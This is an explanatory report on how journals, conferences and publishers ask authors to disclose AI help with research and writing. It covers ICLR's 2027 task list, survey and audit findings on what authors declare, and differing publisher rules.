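# Disclosing AI assistance in research, security work and assessment

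## Why readers want to know whether AI helped

AI disclosure means stating whether and how artificial intelligence helped produce a piece of work. Scientific journals, academic conferences, universities and bug bounty programs (schemes that pay outsiders for reporting security flaws) increasingly ask for it. This report calls such a requirement a disclosure rule, and the statement that an author, reviewer, student or bug reporter makes in response a declaration. Nearly all disclosure rules date from after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They mainly concern large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system that powers ChatGPT and produces text or code in response to instructions.

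An LLM can help a researcher in very different ways, from correcting the grammar of a paragraph to finding literature, writing analysis code or proposing a hypothesis. An AI agent can do several of these tasks in a row. The user gives it a goal, and it plans the steps and carries them out with other software. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026) describes agents that review the literature, design and perform experiments, analyse the data and write the paper, mostly still under human supervision.

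### What a reader infers from a paper

A researcher might find a link between two drugs and kidney damage in hospital records and submit a paper about it to a journal. An editor looks at the paper first and may reject it before it reaches any reviewers, which is called desk rejection. Otherwise, the editor sends it out for peer review, in which other specialists in the field assess the work and advise on whether to publish it.

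Suppose the author had an LLM write the code for the statistics and draft the discussion. Reviewers and later readers infer from the paper that the link is real, that the author deserves credit for finding it, and that the author knows how to do this sort of analysis. The LLM's help affects each of these inferences differently.

Whether the link is real does not depend on who wrote the code, and anyone with the records could rerun the analysis. Few readers do, so they go by signs of care such as clear prose, a sensible method and a full list of references. An LLM can supply all of these in minutes, and it can also invent the references. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) point out in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* that such tools may let authors skip intellectual work that readers used to take as a sign of rigorous human effort. A declaration gives a reviewer some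 idea of where to check harder. In explaining its disclosure rule, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL, 2023), which runs a leading conference on language technology, noted that reviewers give their time for free and may want assurance that nobody also expects them to hunt for a model's errors and plagiarism.

An author may deserve less credit for a paper if an LLM helped, even if every claim in it is correct. The author loses little credit if the LLM wrote routine code, but much more if it proposed looking at those two drugs in the first place. The author's blame does not shrink along with the credit. NUS Medicine's *Large language models praise blame personalisation and co-creation* compares the user of an LLM to Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who is to blame for the mess his spell makes but would not have earned full credit if it had happened to work.

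AI help most easily undermines what readers conclude about an author's ability. A hospital hiring a statistician may treat an applicant's paper as evidence of skill, and help from an LLM weakens that evidence even if the code is right. This also hurts authors who had no help, because an employer who cannot tell the two groups apart has to give less weight to both groups' papers. AI help is material assistance if it would change what a reader concludes about the reliability of the work, the credit for it or its author's ability, so a spelling check hardly ever counts.

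Readers draw the same inferences from other documents, but how much each inference matters varies. A company that receives a bug report mostly wants to know whether the flaw exists. If its engineers can reproduce the flaw, they will fix it, whoever or whatever found it. AI help worries them chiefly because a plausible report of a nonexistent flaw can take hours to rule out. An editor who asks for a peer review wants a particular expert's judgement. ACL told reviewers for its 2023 conference that each review would go to the paper's authors, the other reviewers and several levels of chairs, all of whom need to know that somebody qualified has read the paper and formed a view. A teacher who marks a student essay needs it as evidence of what the student can do, and hardly needs its conclusions. Writing the essay is also part of the training, because students develop understanding by writing,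 as American writing teachers argued in AWAC's *Artificial Intelligence Writing Tools in Writing Across the Curriculum Settings* (2023).

### Four kinds of rule

Organisations have responded with four kinds of rules, which people often confuse. A ban forbids some uses of AI. Conditional permission allows a use within limits. Under a disclosure rule, authors declare any use of AI. A responsibility rule makes the author answerable for everything in the work, whatever tool produced it.

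Much of the confusion arises because a single policy often contains several of these rules. Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023) described a revised policy at the *Science* journals that contained all four. Reviewers could not use AI, because doing so might breach the confidentiality of manuscripts. Authors could include AI-generated images only with the editors' explicit permission. They could include AI-written text if they noted it in the cover letter and the acknowledgements, and gave the full prompt and the version of the tool. They remained accountable for accuracy and any plagiarism.

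Bans can also be narrower than they sound. In January 2023 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) prohibited LLM-generated text in papers. ICML's *Clarification on Large Language Model Policy LLM* (2023) then explained that this meant text produced entirely by a model, and that authors could still use an LLM to polish their own sentences. Elsevier, a large journal publisher, had a similar policy, but framed it as permission with conditions. It let authors use AI to improve readability and language, but not for key tasks such as interpreting data or drawing scientific conclusions, according to *Scientific journals ban ChatGPT use by researchers to author studies* (Sankaran, 2023).

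Declaring AI use under a ban means admitting a breach, whereas under a disclosure rule it should carry no penalty, and the breach is failing to declare. Authors are responsible for their work in either case, so declaring the use of an LLM doesn't excuse a reference it invented. They must also still declare its use even if they have checked every line. Readers seem to want both a declaration and an acceptance of responsibility. In Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey of 109 computer science researchers, 71% expected a declaration to include a statement that the authors take responsibility for the work. The respondents volunteered through professional networks and mailing lists, so they may care more about the subject than most of their colleagues do.

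### Acknowledgements, ghostwriters and conflicts of interest

Researchers already had ways of reporting help and influence. The oldest is the acknowledgement, in which authors thank colleagues whose contributions didn't earn them authorship. In 2023, ACL suggested that authors acknowledge a model if its output gave them a new idea of the sort for which they would thank a human colleague. It also suggested that they look for the idea's source, since the idea most likely came from other people's work. Unlike a colleague, however, an LLM can't reliably confirm what it contributed, object to how the authors describe its contribution, or answer questions years later.

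Rules against ghostwriting are a closer comparison. They forbid authors to hide a contributor, typically a professional writer paid by a drug company, behind the names of well-known doctors. Some commentators have called AI a ghost author in the same sense. Resnik and colleagues reject the label because it implies that the software has an author's rights and responsibilities. Ghostwriting hides a person who ought to answer for the paper, and perhaps a company with something to sell, but there is no such person to name when an LLM writes a paragraph.

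Conflict-of-interest statements resemble AI declarations most in form. The form that Morrison (2023) completed for a paper on AI and scientific integrity asks about all support for the manuscript, including medical writing, and about grants, royalties and consulting fees over the previous 36 months. Such a form reveals motives that could have swayed the author, whereas an AI declaration describes how the work was done. Outsiders can sometimes catch a false conflict-of-interest statement because whoever made a payment also has a record of it, but the only traces of AI help may be in the author's own user account. Authors can also recognise a fee fairly easily, but they may not realise they have any AI help to declare, since AI now comes built into search engines and word processors.

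### The first rules, in 2023

Publishers wrote their first rules on AI after papers began to list ChatGPT as an author. By January 2023 at least four articles had done so, according to Nature's *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers* (2023). Almost all publishers refused to accept AI as an author, but they disagreed over whether researchers could use it. The *Science* journals banned AI-generated text, figures and images, and their editor-in-chief warned that a breach could count as scientific misconduct comparable to plagiarism. Springer Nature, the publisher of *Nature*, let researchers use LLMs if they documented it in the methods or acknowledgements; Futurism quoted *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, as saying that "outright bans of anything don't work". Also in January, ACL added a question about writing assistants to a checklist that all its authors had to complete,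 and stated that the answers were not meant to trigger automatic desk rejection. In May the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations guide many medical journals, issued its first guidance on AI, as EMWA's *ICMJE Recommendations Update (May 2023)* (2023) recorded. The guidance allowed researchers to write and revise manuscripts with AI if they disclosed how they had used it, The Hospitalist reported, and it also ruled out AI authors. *Science* dropped its ban that November, and requiring disclosure became the usual policy. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Academic Publishers Are Missing the Point on ChatGPT* (2023) criticised several publishers for focusing on the obscure matter of ChatGPT as an author and ignoring its many other uses. Later rules have covered those uses in more detail, and since January 2026 the ICMJE recommendations have had a separate section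 on AI, as ICMJE (2026) announced.

### The ethical case for disclosure

Mohammad Hosseini, David Resnik and Kristi Holmes made a much-cited early argument for disclosure in a 2023 article in the journal *Research Ethics*. In a poster on the same work, *Transparent disclosure of artificial intelligence tools in writing scholarly manuscripts*, Hosseini and Holmes compare four options. They argue that a journal could not enforce a ban on AI-generated text, and that a ban would lead people to hide their use and take a useful tool away from those who write in a second language. (Ethan Perez, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, made the same complaint about ICML's rule, according to VentureBeat's *That's so meta ML conference debates use of ChatGPT in papers*.) Hosseini and Holmes also reject listing the AI as an author or thanking it in the acknowledgements, because an LLM has no free will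 and cannot bear moral or legal responsibility. They recommend disclosing its use in the text and the references, as with other software. The disclosure should say who used the model, when, with which prompts and for which sections, and an appendix should include a record of the conversation.

The point about responsibility needs more defence now that agents can do most of the work on a paper. Resnik and colleagues defend it with an analogy. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop has caused the damage but is not to blame, because the child cannot yet act on moral principles. The parent may well be to blame, because the parent can act on them and had a duty to watch the child. Resnik and colleagues liken the AI agent to the child and the researcher to the parent. They grant that philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could be a moral agent, and leave open that one might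 be some day. Levy (2025) raises another objection, that in large collaborations often no human can answer for the whole paper either, so being unable to do so cannot by itself rule out AI. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, replies that each contributor need answer only for the claims in their own part, and that a model cannot do even that.

If researchers are responsible for their work anyway, what does disclosing AI use add? In *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues (2025) restate the original case as three arguments: disclosure stops researchers from taking credit for a machine's work, lets others evaluate the paper's claims critically, and helps editors see whether a submission complies with their policy. Resnik and colleagues (October 2026) keep the first two arguments and extend the second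 to cover whether others can reproduce the work. They drop the third, which is a little circular as a reason for having the policy, and add accountability and trust.

The case that disclosure helps readers evaluate work is strong for code, data and analysis, where a reader who knows the tool and its version can look for its typical faults. But the disclosure has to be detailed. As Hosseini and colleagues observe, readers can't tell from a blanket statement that ChatGPT assisted with the writing which sentences to read with caution, and a statement that identified them would be very burdensome to compile. A more practical reason for disclosure is accountability. If someone later suspects that a data set contains invented values, investigators can start from the disclosure, and an author who declared the use honestly can point to it.

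The evidence on trust is mixed. In a 2023 experiment summarised by Mirończuk, Niszczota and Conway asked 402 lay people in the United States about researchers who delegated part of a project to either a language model or a PhD student. Participants found delegation to the model less morally acceptable, trusted the researcher less to oversee future projects and expected less accurate work. They weren't told whether the researcher had checked the output, which a good declaration would say. In a 2026 study by Akpinar and colleagues, participants read research abstracts. According to Mohapatra and Pruthi, those who saw no declaration began to speculate about where the text came from, while a declaration settled the question and raised trust. Disclosure may therefore build trust in the literature as a whole but offer little reassurance to an author who discloses before others do.

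Hosseini and Holmes, who wrote the 2023 article with a third colleague, have since narrowed their position. In 2025, with Gordijn and Kaebnick, they argued that authors should be free to decide whether to declare help with grammar, style and readability. One of their reasons is that a mandate would be superfluous because nobody could enforce it, since software cannot always detect AI-generated text. In a 2026 article, Hosseini, Resnik and Pennock answer critics who make a similar argument, that barring AI authors is pointless when no one can tell who wrote what. They reply that journals could never reliably detect human ghostwriters either, and this did not make ghostwriting acceptable. The two positions are compatible only if difficulty of enforcement does not determine whether a rule is justified. The 2025 argument seems to depend instead on the point that polishing a sentence changes little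 of what a reader would conclude, which does not apply when an agent designed the experiment.

None of the arguments in either list concerns the author's ability. That is natural in publication ethics, which deals with papers, but it means that the case for disclosure does not apply unchanged to student essays or peer reviews. Mirończuk comes closest to addressing ability with the idea of "authorial warrant", a contributor's capacity to understand, justify and defend the claims in their part of the work. An author can have this without being able to produce the result unaided, so it is a lower standard than an examiner would apply. Even so, a declaration cannot establish that the author meets it. In Mirończuk's example, "I used model X to suggest citations" identifies an activity but leaves open whether the author read the papers. *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* (2025), which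 draws on interviews with editors of journals on health professions education, advises authors to include how they evaluated the AI's influence on the work. That helps, but it is still the author's own account. Mirończuk's practical test is whether the author can reconstruct the reasoning. The surest way to find out is to question the author in person, as universities do in oral examinations, but journals almost never do this.

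## Which kinds of AI help must be disclosed

Authors differ on whether an LLM's help would change what readers conclude about the work, so journals and conferences have written more concrete tests for which help must be disclosed. These tests also vary, and the same help may have to be disclosed under one but not another. Some cover any use of AI. Others cover only substantial use, only new ideas and text, or only AI that forms part of the method, and the newest lists research tasks.

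### Any use or substantial use

The broadest rule requires authors to disclose any use of AI at all. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, applied this rule to papers for its 2026 meeting, based on its code of ethics, which obliges authors to acknowledge all contributions to the research. Authors had to declare an LLM's help with grammar as well as its help with ideas, experiment code or analysis, and they risked desk rejection if they didn't. Under this rule authors don't have to decide which uses matter, but readers have to pick out the few important declarations from thousands about grammar. The rule is also hard to follow strictly, since an author who reads the AI summary above search results has used an LLM.

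In *Disclosing artificial intelligence use in scientific research and publication* (2025), Resnik and Hosseini proposed a narrower test, which makes disclosure mandatory only if the use of AI was both intentional and substantial. Use is intentional if the author uses the AI directly and for a specific purpose, which excludes AI that happens to run inside a search engine. It is substantial if, for instance, the AI produces evidence, directly affects the results, or generates or analyses content, data or images. AI agents can do all of this, so Resnik and colleagues conclude that authors should declare them, giving the system's name and version and exactly what it did.

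It is hard to tell which AI use counts as "substantial". As *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* points out, "when in doubt, disclose" seems simple, but it doesn't tell authors where journal editors draw the line. An international group is now trying to set a common threshold for every field. Its July 2026 consultation paper, *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026), proposes that authors declare any AI use that substantively shapes or replaces human judgement, or otherwise substantively influences the research or its reporting. Authors would decide by asking whether a "disciplinary peer", meaning a reviewer or reader from their own field, would reasonably need to know about the AI use to understand how they did the research or to assess its reliability.

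Under this proposal, if an AI made a decision that an expert would normally make, authors should count it even if they verified the result afterwards. Minor uses can also add up, since accepting two hundred suggested rewordings may shift a paper's emphasis even though accepting one would hardly change it. Help with spelling, grammar, polishing and formatting is generally exempt.

Weaver and colleagues decided against a numerical threshold because there is no clear way to calculate what proportion of a study's outcomes AI influenced. The drawback is that answers will vary by field. They note that language editing may be routine in some disciplines and substantive in others, such as philosophy. Their proposal also includes 18 categories of task, from idea generation to editing, as a common vocabulary for whatever passes the threshold. The proposal is not yet binding. The Scholarly Kitchen's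 *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026) gives late 2026 to early 2027 as the period for refining a draft, which the organisers call the "Vancouver Standard".

The peer question is close to the definition of material assistance, but it covers how the research was done and whether it is reliable, not the author's ability.

### Ideas, text and methods

ACL's test depends on what the AI contributed. The current version, by Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka (2024), in *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics*, dates from 2024, and ACL last approved revisions in September 2025. Authors must disclose any use of generative AI to create content in their acknowledgements. The policy then distinguishes six cases:

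- **Language help:** Authors may use a model to paraphrase or polish their own text. They needn't disclose tools that only proofread.
- **Predictive typing:** They needn't disclose this either.
- **Literature search:** The usual standards for accurate and thorough citation apply.
- **Low-novelty text:** If a model wrote a passage about existing ideas, authors should specify where and convince reviewers that they checked it.
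- **New ideas:** As ACL suggested in 2023, authors should disclose an idea for which they would have credited a human colleague.
- **New ideas and new text together:** ACL does not accept that a model can meet the requirements of co-authorship.

The comparison with a colleague makes this mainly a test of credit, which authors can apply easily because they already know whom they would thank. The test works less well for language help. Paraphrasing a whole page goes beyond proofreading, but Cahill and colleagues don't say whether authors must mention it. ACL was more explicit about the last case in 2023, when it discouraged submissions in which a model supplied both the ideas and the text, but invited authors who disagreed to make their case to the reviewers.

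In April 2023, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2023), a large society for computer scientists, approved a policy that requires authors to fully disclose content created by generative AI, including text, tables, graphs, code, data and citations. It exempts basic word processing, spelling and grammar correction, and translation. ACM also promised to update the policy as the line between generative AI and ordinary word processors blurs.

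NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, expects main-track authors to describe the use of agents or LLMs in implementing their method if it is an "important, original, or non-standard component of the approach" (NeurIPS, 2026). Its example is a paper about using an LLM to guide a search. Authors need not mention spell checkers, grammar suggestions, editing aids or basic code assistance. The core of this wording dates from 2025, but the 2026 version added agents and widened the exemption for programming, which had covered only aid "for editing purposes".

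This is an ordinary rule about describing methods, applied to AI. It gives readers what they need to repeat an experiment, but it isn't designed to reveal who thought of the experiment or wrote the paper.

### What researchers want authors to declare

In a study published in August 2026, Mohapatra and Pruthi compared such rules with what researchers want and what authors do. They began with a census of 65 leading computer science conferences, taken in January 2026 and revised in May, and found disclosure rules at 35 of them, including 17 of 29 conferences on computer systems and 7 of 13 on AI. ICML had none. Of the 35 conferences with rules, 29 closely followed a professional society's policy, and 21 of those used ACM's. The main societies had revised their policies only one to four times since early 2023, mostly in minor ways, although AI tools had changed enormously. None of the societies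 specified which details a declaration should contain.

The survey's 109 respondents rated how necessary it was to disclose AI help with 21 research tasks, from 1 (authors need not disclose it) to 5 (they always should). They rated each task three times: with no information about human involvement, with high involvement (the author did most of the work and supervised the AI closely) and with low involvement (the AI did most of the work under loose supervision).

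The average rating was 2.95, almost exactly "sometimes". Ratings were highest for research design and lowest for writing, but they varied more between individual tasks than between phases of research. Generating synthetic data scored 4.02 and proposing new hypotheses 3.54, while creating or editing code scored 2.96 and finding relevant literature 2.46.

To separate the effect of involvement from that of the task, Mohapatra and Pruthi fitted a statistical model with this structure:

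*rating = baseline + task effect + involvement effect + respondent effect + error*

The respondent effect allows for some people being stricter than others about everything. Compared with ratings that specified no level of involvement, low involvement raised the rating by 0.49 points (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.55) and high involvement lowered it by 0.44 (0.38 to 0.51). The 0.93-point difference between low and high involvement is nearly as large as the gap between proposing a hypothesis and finding literature, so how closely the author supervised the AI matters almost as much to these respondents as what the AI did.

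The model adds the same amount for every task, but the effect of human involvement varied by task. In data analysis, low involvement raised the median rating by one point, while high involvement lowered it by less than half a point. For idea generation and research design, high involvement had the larger effect, lowering the median by one point. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest that readers worry about errors in a loosely supervised analysis, whereas for ideas they want assurance that a human stayed in charge.

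These ratings come from a self-selected group with an average age of 27. Of the 109 respondents, 70 had at most three years of research experience, 56 had reviewed papers for less than a year, and 86 worked in India or the United States. Experienced reviewers and editors, who rely on declarations most, may have different priorities. Respondents also disagreed widely, so an average near 3 includes people who would disclose nearly everything and others who would disclose very little.

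### What authors actually declare

The third part of the study was an audit of 13,867 declarations from two conferences. Of these, 12,577 came from the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a rate of 64%. The other 1,290 came from the 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language technology conference that follows ACL's policy, a rate of 40%. The rates aren't quite comparable because the ICLR figure includes rejected and withdrawn papers. ICLR also encouraged authors to put the declaration in a separate section of the paper, whereas EMNLP authors could answer in a checklist.

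Authors mostly declared the help that survey respondents cared least about. Editing appeared in 96.5% of ICLR declarations and 81.4% of EMNLP declarations. Code came next, at 16.1% and 23.3%. Only 2.1% of ICLR declarations mentioned synthetic data and 1.6% mentioned translation, and the EMNLP figures were similarly low. Most respondents wanted authors to explicitly accept responsibility for the work, but only 23% of ICLR declarations and 2% of EMNLP declarations included such a statement. Almost half of the ICLR authors who made a declaration listed tasks for which they had *not* used AI, the detail respondents considered least necessary.

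Mohapatra and Pruthi describe this as a large disconnect between expectations and practice, but the figures support a weaker conclusion because the audit shows only the uses authors declared. The gap might arise because nearly everyone polishes text with an LLM while few use one for translation, and Mohapatra and Pruthi offer much the same explanation. Finding out whether authors withheld any uses would require comparing their declarations with what they actually did.

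The automated coding is another reason for caution. Mohapatra and Pruthi used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to find the declarations and sort their contents, and checked its sorting against three human annotators on 100 declarations. On a scale that penalises both missed and wrong labels, Gemini scored 96.5% for the kinds of detail and 90.6% for the tasks. The humans' agreement with one another on tasks was 88.8%, so Gemini did about as well as another person would have. But a sample of 100 would contain only about two declarations of synthetic data, too few to test how well Gemini recognises them.

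The instructions for finding declarations may have distorted the results more. Mohapatra and Pruthi told Gemini to look for dedicated statements about preparing the manuscript, and to skip any LLM use that ICLR authors mentioned only in their methods, experiments or results. An author who generated a training data set with an LLM and described this fully in the methods section would not count as having declared it, even though that section is the natural place for the information and where NeurIPS would want it. The 2.1% figure probably understates how often authors tell readers about synthetic data.

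The audit also found, without relying on such classifications, that one declaration appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. In it, the authors stated that an LLM had helped only with language, not with the ideas, methods or experimental design, and that they took full responsibility. Mohapatra and Pruthi checked and found that the papers had no authors in common. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged the declaration as AI-generated. All 95 declarations could still be true, since many authors use LLMs only for polishing. But readers learn little from a declaration that authors seem to have copied or generated, even though this one contained every detail that respondents wanted.

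### ICLR 2027's task list

Mohapatra and Pruthi recommend that conferences replace blanket rules with lists of tasks. They would make disclosure mandatory for the three tasks with an average rating of at least 3.5, recommended for the thirteen rated from 2.5 up to 3.5, and optional for the five rated below 2.5.

For its 2027 meeting, ICLR dropped the any-use test for authors and adopted such a list. (Reviewers must still declare any use of AI tools, under ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*.) The AI statement is now a required section of every paper and doesn't count towards the page limit. According to ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, authors must disclose AI help with the following:

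- generating synthetic data, cleaning and reformatting data sets, qualitative and thematic analysis, and interpreting results
- developing theoretical models or conceptual frameworks, and proposing or refining hypotheses
- formulating mathematical claims, providing critical ingredients for proving them, and writing proofs
- designing methods or experiments or giving feedback on them, and implementing methods
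- translation

Disclosure is recommended but not required for everything else on the list. This includes drafting parts of the paper, editing for readability, creating or editing code, and making figures or other artifacts. It also includes brainstorming, identifying gaps in research, searching for and summarising literature, transcribing recordings, writing survey questions and suggesting experimental parameters. The smallest tasks are formatting references and suggesting a title, keywords or structure.

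The list closely resembles the one in the study, but ICLR drew the line in a different place.

| Task | Average rating | Level suggested by Mohapatra and Pruthi | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate synthetic data | 4.02 | Mandatory | Required |
| Propose new hypotheses | 3.54 | Mandatory | Required |
| Translate a paper | 3.31 | Recommended | Required |
| Clean and reformat data | 3.24 | Recommended | Required |
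| Create or modify figures | 3.00 | Recommended | Recommended |
| Create or edit code | 2.96 | Recommended | Recommended |
| Find relevant literature | 2.46 | Optional | Recommended |

ICLR's stricter treatment of translation and data cleaning has a basis in the survey. Eight tasks scored significantly higher than the task with the median rating, and ICLR requires disclosure of AI help with seven of them. The eighth, recognising patterns in data, is not on ICLR's list, although "interpret results" may cover it. ICLR also added tasks the survey left out, including the three concerning mathematics.

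Translation remains the most contested item. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that it can introduce subtle errors, which is a good reason to tell readers. But ACM exempts it, and so does the journal JCOM, whose *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* counts it as routine editing. Disclosing it may also reveal that an author isn't a native English speaker, and Mohapatra and Pruthi warn that this could reinforce reviewers' biases. They suggest hiding declarations of language support during peer review. *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* proposes that authors tell editors about all AI use, but tell readers only in proportion to the risk that it influenced the science. Either solution seems better than ICLR's for translation, because an editor can have the translated passage checked without revealing the author's first language to everyone.

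ICLR also supplies a template, which matches the one in the study almost word for word. Authors list the compulsory tasks for which they used AI, those for which they didn't, and those that don't apply to their paper. They may add recommended tasks. They then state that they reviewed all AI-assisted work, explain how, and take responsibility for the result. ICLR's examples of checks include manually searching the literature for possible plagiarism in LLM-generated ideas and having two authors test LLM-generated code.

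Survey respondents saw little need for authors to list what they hadn't used AI for, but there is a good argument for doing so. Weaver and colleagues note that if a paper contains no declaration, its authors may have used no AI, used it in ways they thought minor, concealed it, or never considered the question. An honest, explicit "no" rules out most of these. A harder problem is that a template makes it easier to paste in the same text without thinking, as apparently happened with those 95 submissions. The best safeguard is the explanation of how authors checked the work, because it is the part least likely to fit another paper. Mohapatra and Pruthi's own declaration is a good model. They report that they used Claude Code, an AI coding agent, to make their extraction software process papers in parallel, and that they checked the code manually.

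### One paper under seven tests

Suppose a researcher proves that a new way of training neural networks always converges on a solution. An LLM suggested a lemma (an intermediate result) that closed a gap in the proof. It also wrote the code for the experiments, translated the section on earlier work from the researcher's Portuguese, and polished the English elsewhere. The researcher directed and checked all of this work. The table gives the most plausible reading of each test.

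| Test | Lemma | Code | Translation | Polishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any use (ICLR 2026) | Declare | Declare | Declare | Declare |
| Intentional and substantial use (Resnik and Hosseini) | Declare | Declare | Unclear | Probably exempt |
| A peer's need to know (Weaver and colleagues, proposed) | Declare | Probably declare | Depends on the field | Exempt |
| New ideas and text (Cahill and colleagues, for ACL) | Declare | Declare | Unclear | Exempt if only proofreading |
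| Generated content (ACM) | Probably declare | Declare | Exempt | Exempt if only spelling and grammar |
| Part of the method (NeurIPS 2026) | Probably exempt | Exempt if basic | Probably exempt | Exempt |
| Task list (ICLR 2027) | Declare | Declare if it implements the method | Declare | Recommended |

The tests disagree most about the lemma. It may be the cleverest step in the paper, and ACL's test would require the author to declare the model's help, just as they would thank a colleague for it. But the NeurIPS rule concerns LLMs used to implement the method, and this LLM plays no part in the training method. A mathematician can check the lemma without knowing where it came from, so leaving out the model's role does little harm to the paper's reliability. But readers will credit the author with an idea that came from a model, and may overestimate what the author could prove alone.

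None of ACL's six cases mentions code, but ACL counts code among an author's works, so its general rule on AI-created content should apply. EMNLP's checklist explicitly includes coding in its question about AI assistants, along with research and writing. ICLR's 2027 list requires authors to disclose help with implementing methods but only recommends disclosing help with creating or editing code. These categories overlap, and most of the important code in a machine learning paper implements the method, so a careful author would disclose AI help with it.

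Under ICLR's 2027 rule, the author would therefore declare the lemma, the implementation and the translation, and could also declare the polishing. The author should also state that they checked the lemma's proof line by line, tested the code on a case with a known answer, and compared the translation with the original.

### Is AI becoming an ordinary tool?

Researchers don't declare that they used a search engine, and a growing number use LLMs just as casually. If AI becomes as ordinary as search, declaring its use may seem pointless. Hosseini and colleagues accept part of this argument by making disclosure of writing help voluntary. Weaver and colleagues also warn that a separate AI statement singles out one technology, may stigmatise its users, and could feel obsolete once everybody uses it.

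The usual reply is that the task matters more than the tool. Researchers already report ordinary tools if their results depend on them. Resnik and colleagues compare AI agents to statistical software and electron microscopes, which researchers describe in their methods however common they are. Researchers don't usually report using a search engine to find a half-remembered reference, but a systematic review, which is meant to find every study on a question, lists the databases and search terms used.

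Rules based on the type of tool are already becoming hard to apply. According to *Use of artificial intelligence tools in the publishing process*, the publisher Sage requires authors to disclose the use of generative tools such as ChatGPT but not assistive ones such as the writing assistant Grammarly. But a researcher can ask ChatGPT to correct a comma, and writing assistants can now rewrite whole paragraphs. A rule based on the task applies in the same way whichever product the author used.

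The reply is right about lemmas and synthetic data, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. How much readers learn from a declaration depends on what they already assume. If they assume that an LLM wrote the routine code in every paper, they learn nothing from being told so, and would only be surprised to hear that a human wrote it. Task lists will therefore need regular revision, and repeating the survey would be a sensible way to decide what to remove.

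The degree of human involvement matters as well as the tool and the task. By the estimates in Mohapatra and Pruthi's model, translation with little human involvement would rate about 3.8, and generating new hypotheses with high involvement only about 3.1, so the two tasks would swap sides of the proposed 3.5 threshold. AI agents make human involvement harder to ignore, because a user can hand over a whole sequence of tasks and look only at the result. A long list of tasks would then show little about who made the decisions, so the account of what the author supervised and checked may become the most informative part of a declaration.

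## What journals and conferences require of authors

An author who has decided that some AI help needs disclosing must still work out where to report it, how much detail to give, and how an editor will respond. The researcher who found a link between two drugs and kidney damage, and had an LLM write the code and draft the discussion, faces these questions before submitting the paper.

### From the submission form to the published page

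In January 2026, ICMJE added a section on AI to its recommendations. One part of it, *Use of AI by Authors*, advises medical journals to ask every author at submission whether they used AI to produce the work. Authors who did should explain how in both the cover letter and the paper. Normally only the editor sees the cover letter, but reviewers see the paper, and so do readers if the journal accepts it. Under the section's opening part, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, the explanation should at least include which tool the authors used and for what purpose.

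ICMJE only makes recommendations, so publishers decide where in the paper the statement goes. Under Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* (2026), the kidney researcher would declare the LLM's code in the methods section and its work on the discussion in a separate declaration, placed just before the references and published with the article. Springer Nature's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* asks researchers to end the paper with an "AI Use Declaration" that covers the writing and refers readers to the methods for other uses. The JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, asks for help with writing to be disclosed in the acknowledgements. PLOS, a non-profit publisher, asks for all AI use to be disclosed in a dedicated part of the methods, according to Enago's *PLOS AI Guidelines* (2026).

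The *American Journal of Political Science* requires authors to disclose any use of AI twice, once in the text or footnotes and once in a questionnaire at submission (Reiter and Berinsky, *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors*, 2026). In November, Jackson, Williams and colleagues announced in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors* (2026) that the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and its sister journal now require an explicit AI statement in every paper they publish. JCOM asks authors with nothing to report to say so in a sentence. Authors who used AI could say they forgot to include an optional statement, but they can't give that excuse for writing that they used none.

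It is less clear what editors and reviewers should do with a disclosure. The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* tells authors that editors and reviewers will judge whether the use was appropriate. Jackson and colleagues write that there should be no "penalty" for using AI. Most journals give even less guidance, and Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, criticises them for not stating clearly how they evaluate a disclosure.

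### Where the current rules differ

In 2023, Elsevier let authors use AI for little more than improving their language. Its current policy, updated in June 2026, also lets them use AI, including agents, to synthesise literature, identify research gaps and generate ideas, as long as they check and rework the output. The American Physical Society has also widened its rules to cover data analysis and scientific reasoning, according to Knowledgespeak's *American Physical Society updates AI Policy for APS journals*. But the society requires authors to declare any use of AI and to include the tool's version and the instructions they gave it.

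The JAMA Network updated its AI guidance for authors in August 2026. According to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026), the aim is greater transparency, with clear guidance on individual uses. The rules are stricter than most, and RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) summarises them. PLOS revised and centralised its policy in 2026 (PLOS, *Research integrity and publication ethics*). On 2 December, Routledge (2026) set out the changes for PLOS Medicine's authors, reviewers and readers in *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*.

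| Publisher or body | What triggers disclosure | What authors must state | Where | Banned outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE, January 2026 | Any use in producing the work | Tool, purpose, how they used it | Cover letter and relevant section of the paper | AI as author; AI output as a primary source |
| PLOS, 2026 | AI that generates or revises content | Tools, parts affected, how they validated the output | Methods, or acknowledgements if there are no methods | Fabricating or misrepresenting primary data |
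| JAMA Network, August 2026 | Literature search, drafting, translation, research uses | Tool, version, maker, dates, how and where they used it, acceptance of responsibility | Acknowledgements; methods for research uses | AI-drafted opinion pieces, letters and replies to reviewers; AI clinical images outside declared research methods |
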